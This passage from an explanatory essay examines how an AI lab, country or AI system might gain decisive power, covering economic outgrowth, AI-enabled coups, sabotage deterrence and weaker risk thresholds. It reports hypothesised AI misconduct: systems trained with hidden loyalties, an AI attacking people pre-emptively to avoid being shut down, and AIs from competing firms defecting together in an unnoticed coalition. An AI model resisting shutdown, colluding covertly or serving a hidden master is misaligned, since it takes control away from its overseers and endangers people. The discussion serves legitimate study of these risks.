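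A single company would have even less time. In the author's example, a company with a monopoly on the best AI acquires $1 trillion of physical capital, compared with about $400 trillion in the rest of the world, and has nine months before rivals catch up. If its capital doubled every month, it would reach $512 trillion in those nine months. If it doubled once a year, it would reach $1.7 trillion, and overtaking the rest of the world would take more than eight years even if no one else's capital grew. The author first judged it plausible but unlikely that a company would overtake the rest of the world, then found this somewhat more plausible after considering a company that had already been through a software explosion. The government would have strong reasons to intervene before a private company acquired that much industry.

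Even an enormous economic lead may not give control over a state with nuclear weapons. Winter-Levy points out that the United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's output and still can't make it give way on the issues it cares about most. A leader could still make its advantage permanent by claiming resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, and a country with 90% of world output might take a similar share of the solar system's energy and materials before others could get there. Rivals that later learned everything it knew might find little left to claim.

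Outgrowing the rest of the world does not require one project to be far ahead of all the others. Several equally capable companies in one trading bloc could outgrow the countries outside it if the bloc kept its technology to itself. People in the excluded countries would lose influence over the future just as they would if one company had won.

### Seizing a state from within

Kokotajlo imagined a company taking over the American government, which would give it an army, a tax system and nuclear weapons. In his 2021 review he wrote that small groups often gain control of much larger ones, but he did not count the cases. He noted that his corrected model made domination look difficult, which conflicted with his reading of history. By his reading, rapid takeovers had happened many times, and one man could have ended up ruling the world in the twentieth century if events had gone a little differently.

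Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explained in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) why AI might make such takeovers easier. People who seize power have always needed others to help them, or at least to stand aside, and soldiers and officials can refuse. A head of state could replace them with AI systems that obey no one else. Someone at an AI company could train a hidden loyalty into a system that the army later buys. A few people could also keep the strongest systems to themselves, and so be better at planning, hacking or designing weapons than anyone who might stop them.

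These methods differ in how much of a lead they need. Exclusive use of a strong system helps only until the rest of the government has something comparable, perhaps within months. A system with a hidden loyalty needs no lead over other developers' systems, because it only has to be good enough to be given important work. A country with five equally good AI companies would be just as vulnerable if its army bought from the one whose system was compromised, although it could ask the other four to help inspect that system.

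The main obstacle to a coup of this kind is that the state first has to hand over a great deal of power to machines. Armies and ministries adopt new technology slowly, and until AI systems control weapons or essential services, the people who do can still refuse orders. A coup is therefore harder during a takeoff of a few months than after years of routine automation, so a gradual takeoff might be more dangerous in this respect. One LessWrong commenter on the coup report also argued that a plotter would have to trust the AI to seize power and could not easily use people to keep it in check, so an AI with aims of its own could take the power for itself.

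A small group that controlled one state would still not control the world, because other nuclear powers would remain. But if such a group ruled the United States, it could block the profitable sales that would otherwise spread the country's technology. A Forethought paper describes this as one way a country might acquire the discipline it needs to outgrow everyone else.

### What rivals could do

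Other countries could try to stop a leader before it gained control of the world. If they formed a trading bloc with most of the world's output and shared their technology, a leader outside it could not outgrow them on the curve above. Forethought's author also considers whether countries would hesitate to join a bloc that meant to leave others behind. Suppose 51 of 100 equal traders exclude the other 49. A group of 26 of the 51 could then exclude the remaining 25, so anyone who foresees this has a reason to oppose the first exclusion. The author does not find this argument very strong, because a shared ideology or a single government could hold the winning group together.

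An embargo would hurt any leader that needed foreign parts, and no country can make advanced chips alone. But it would work slowly against a lead in software. If a company expected its computing power to grow 4.5-fold a year, the recent rate for training runs, three months without new chips would leave it with about two-thirds of what it had planned, and it could keep improving its software on the machines it already had. One commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* thought even a small nation could outgrow everyone else with a large enough head start, "Years definitely, months maybe", but only if nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong embargo.

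Sabotage would be faster. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposed that the great powers deter one another from seeking dominance by threatening to disable any AI project that sought it. It was written by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They called this arrangement "mutually assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War's mutually assured destruction. Sabotage could range from quiet interference with training runs to cyberattacks and, at the extreme, physical strikes on data centres. According to Perry World House's summary of the argument, a rival's approach to superintelligent AI could create an opportunity for a disarming strike, and only a carefully calibrated threat of sabotage would keep relations between the powers stable.

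The threat has to work early. Pimpale points out that once the gap is large enough, the leader has already trained the AI that makes it dangerous, and that attacks on data centres or researchers would probably start a war. On the explosive curve, software is 52 times as efficient a week before the end as it was a year before the end. A government that needed six months to detect a project, agree on a response and carry it out would have to begin when software was only twice as efficient as at the start of that year. Nobody could be sure at that point that the rest of the growth would follow, so governments would either act on weak evidence or wait too long.

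Rivals would also find it harder to monitor the AI projects they were threatening. With fewer human researchers to spy on, they would depend more on hacking, and the same LessWrong commenter thought a country further into an intelligence explosion would be much harder to hack. Under nuclear deterrence, each side can count many of the other's missiles and recognise an attack. With AI, a sabotaged training run may look like one that failed by accident, and a legitimate research project may look like a bid for world control.

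Threats could provoke the takeover they were meant to prevent. Sotala observed that an AI that depends on people for electricity and repairs has a reason to wait until it can manage without them. But if it thinks people are about to destroy it, it may attack while still unsure whether it could rebuild afterwards. A government that expects to lose its AI programme soon has the same reason to act early.

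Deterrence by sabotage looks most useful against one conspicuous project in a takeoff that lasts years, and least useful against a dozen similar projects in several countries, since stopping one would leave the others running. A treaty could cover all of them, but Pimpale doubts that the leader would sign one that benefited only the laggards.

### Weaker thresholds than world domination

These obstacles all make it harder to dominate the world, but AI could do irreversible harm without anyone dominating it. Sotala later proposed the idea of a major strategic advantage, which is large enough to pose a catastrophic risk to human society. Unlike the holder of a DSA, its holder need not be able to defeat everyone else or govern afterwards, and several parties can have one at the same time. For example, more than one nuclear power could cause a catastrophe, but none could take over the world.

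How large an advantage an AI would need also depends on its goals. In Sotala's earlier essay, an AI that cares about people who are alive now can't use methods that would kill many of them, so it needs more skill to take control. An AI whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi has no such restriction. It might also need only a short lead, because it need only stay ahead until it has done the damage and can keep itself running.

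Kokotajlo's alternative is the point of no return, after which people can no longer prevent a bad outcome. It could come well before the outcome itself, and it doesn't require any developer to have an advantage over the others. A government might pass such a point when it could no longer run its army or power grid without AI systems it didn't control, even if it kept holding elections and passing laws for years.

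In 2021 the disaster Kokotajlo found most plausible was a version of one Christiano had described, in which many automated systems fail together. In Kokotajlo's version, the AIs decide it is time to defect and form a coalition, much as people do in a coup or a revolution. No company would have to be ahead of the others, and the spread of similar AI systems to every developer might make such a coalition easier to form. Yudkowsky feared something similar in 2008 from a foom spread across many AIs. The scenario assumes that systems from competing companies would have compatible aims and could coordinate without anyone noticing, and Kokotajlo's review gives no evidence for either assumption.

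Kokotajlo and a commenter also discussed how to tell when such a point was near. The commenter suggested starting with an upper limit. An AI that controlled more than half of the world's output could probably win by military force alone, so the real threshold must be lower. North Korea's resistance to much richer countries is a reason to doubt even this limit when the opponents have nuclear weapons. Kokotajlo preferred to list the skills, alone or in combination, that would be dangerous if one group or AIs in general had enough of them, and then find a way to measure each. Persuasion would be on such a list, and an AI that was very good at it might affect who governs a country long before it affected the size of the economy.
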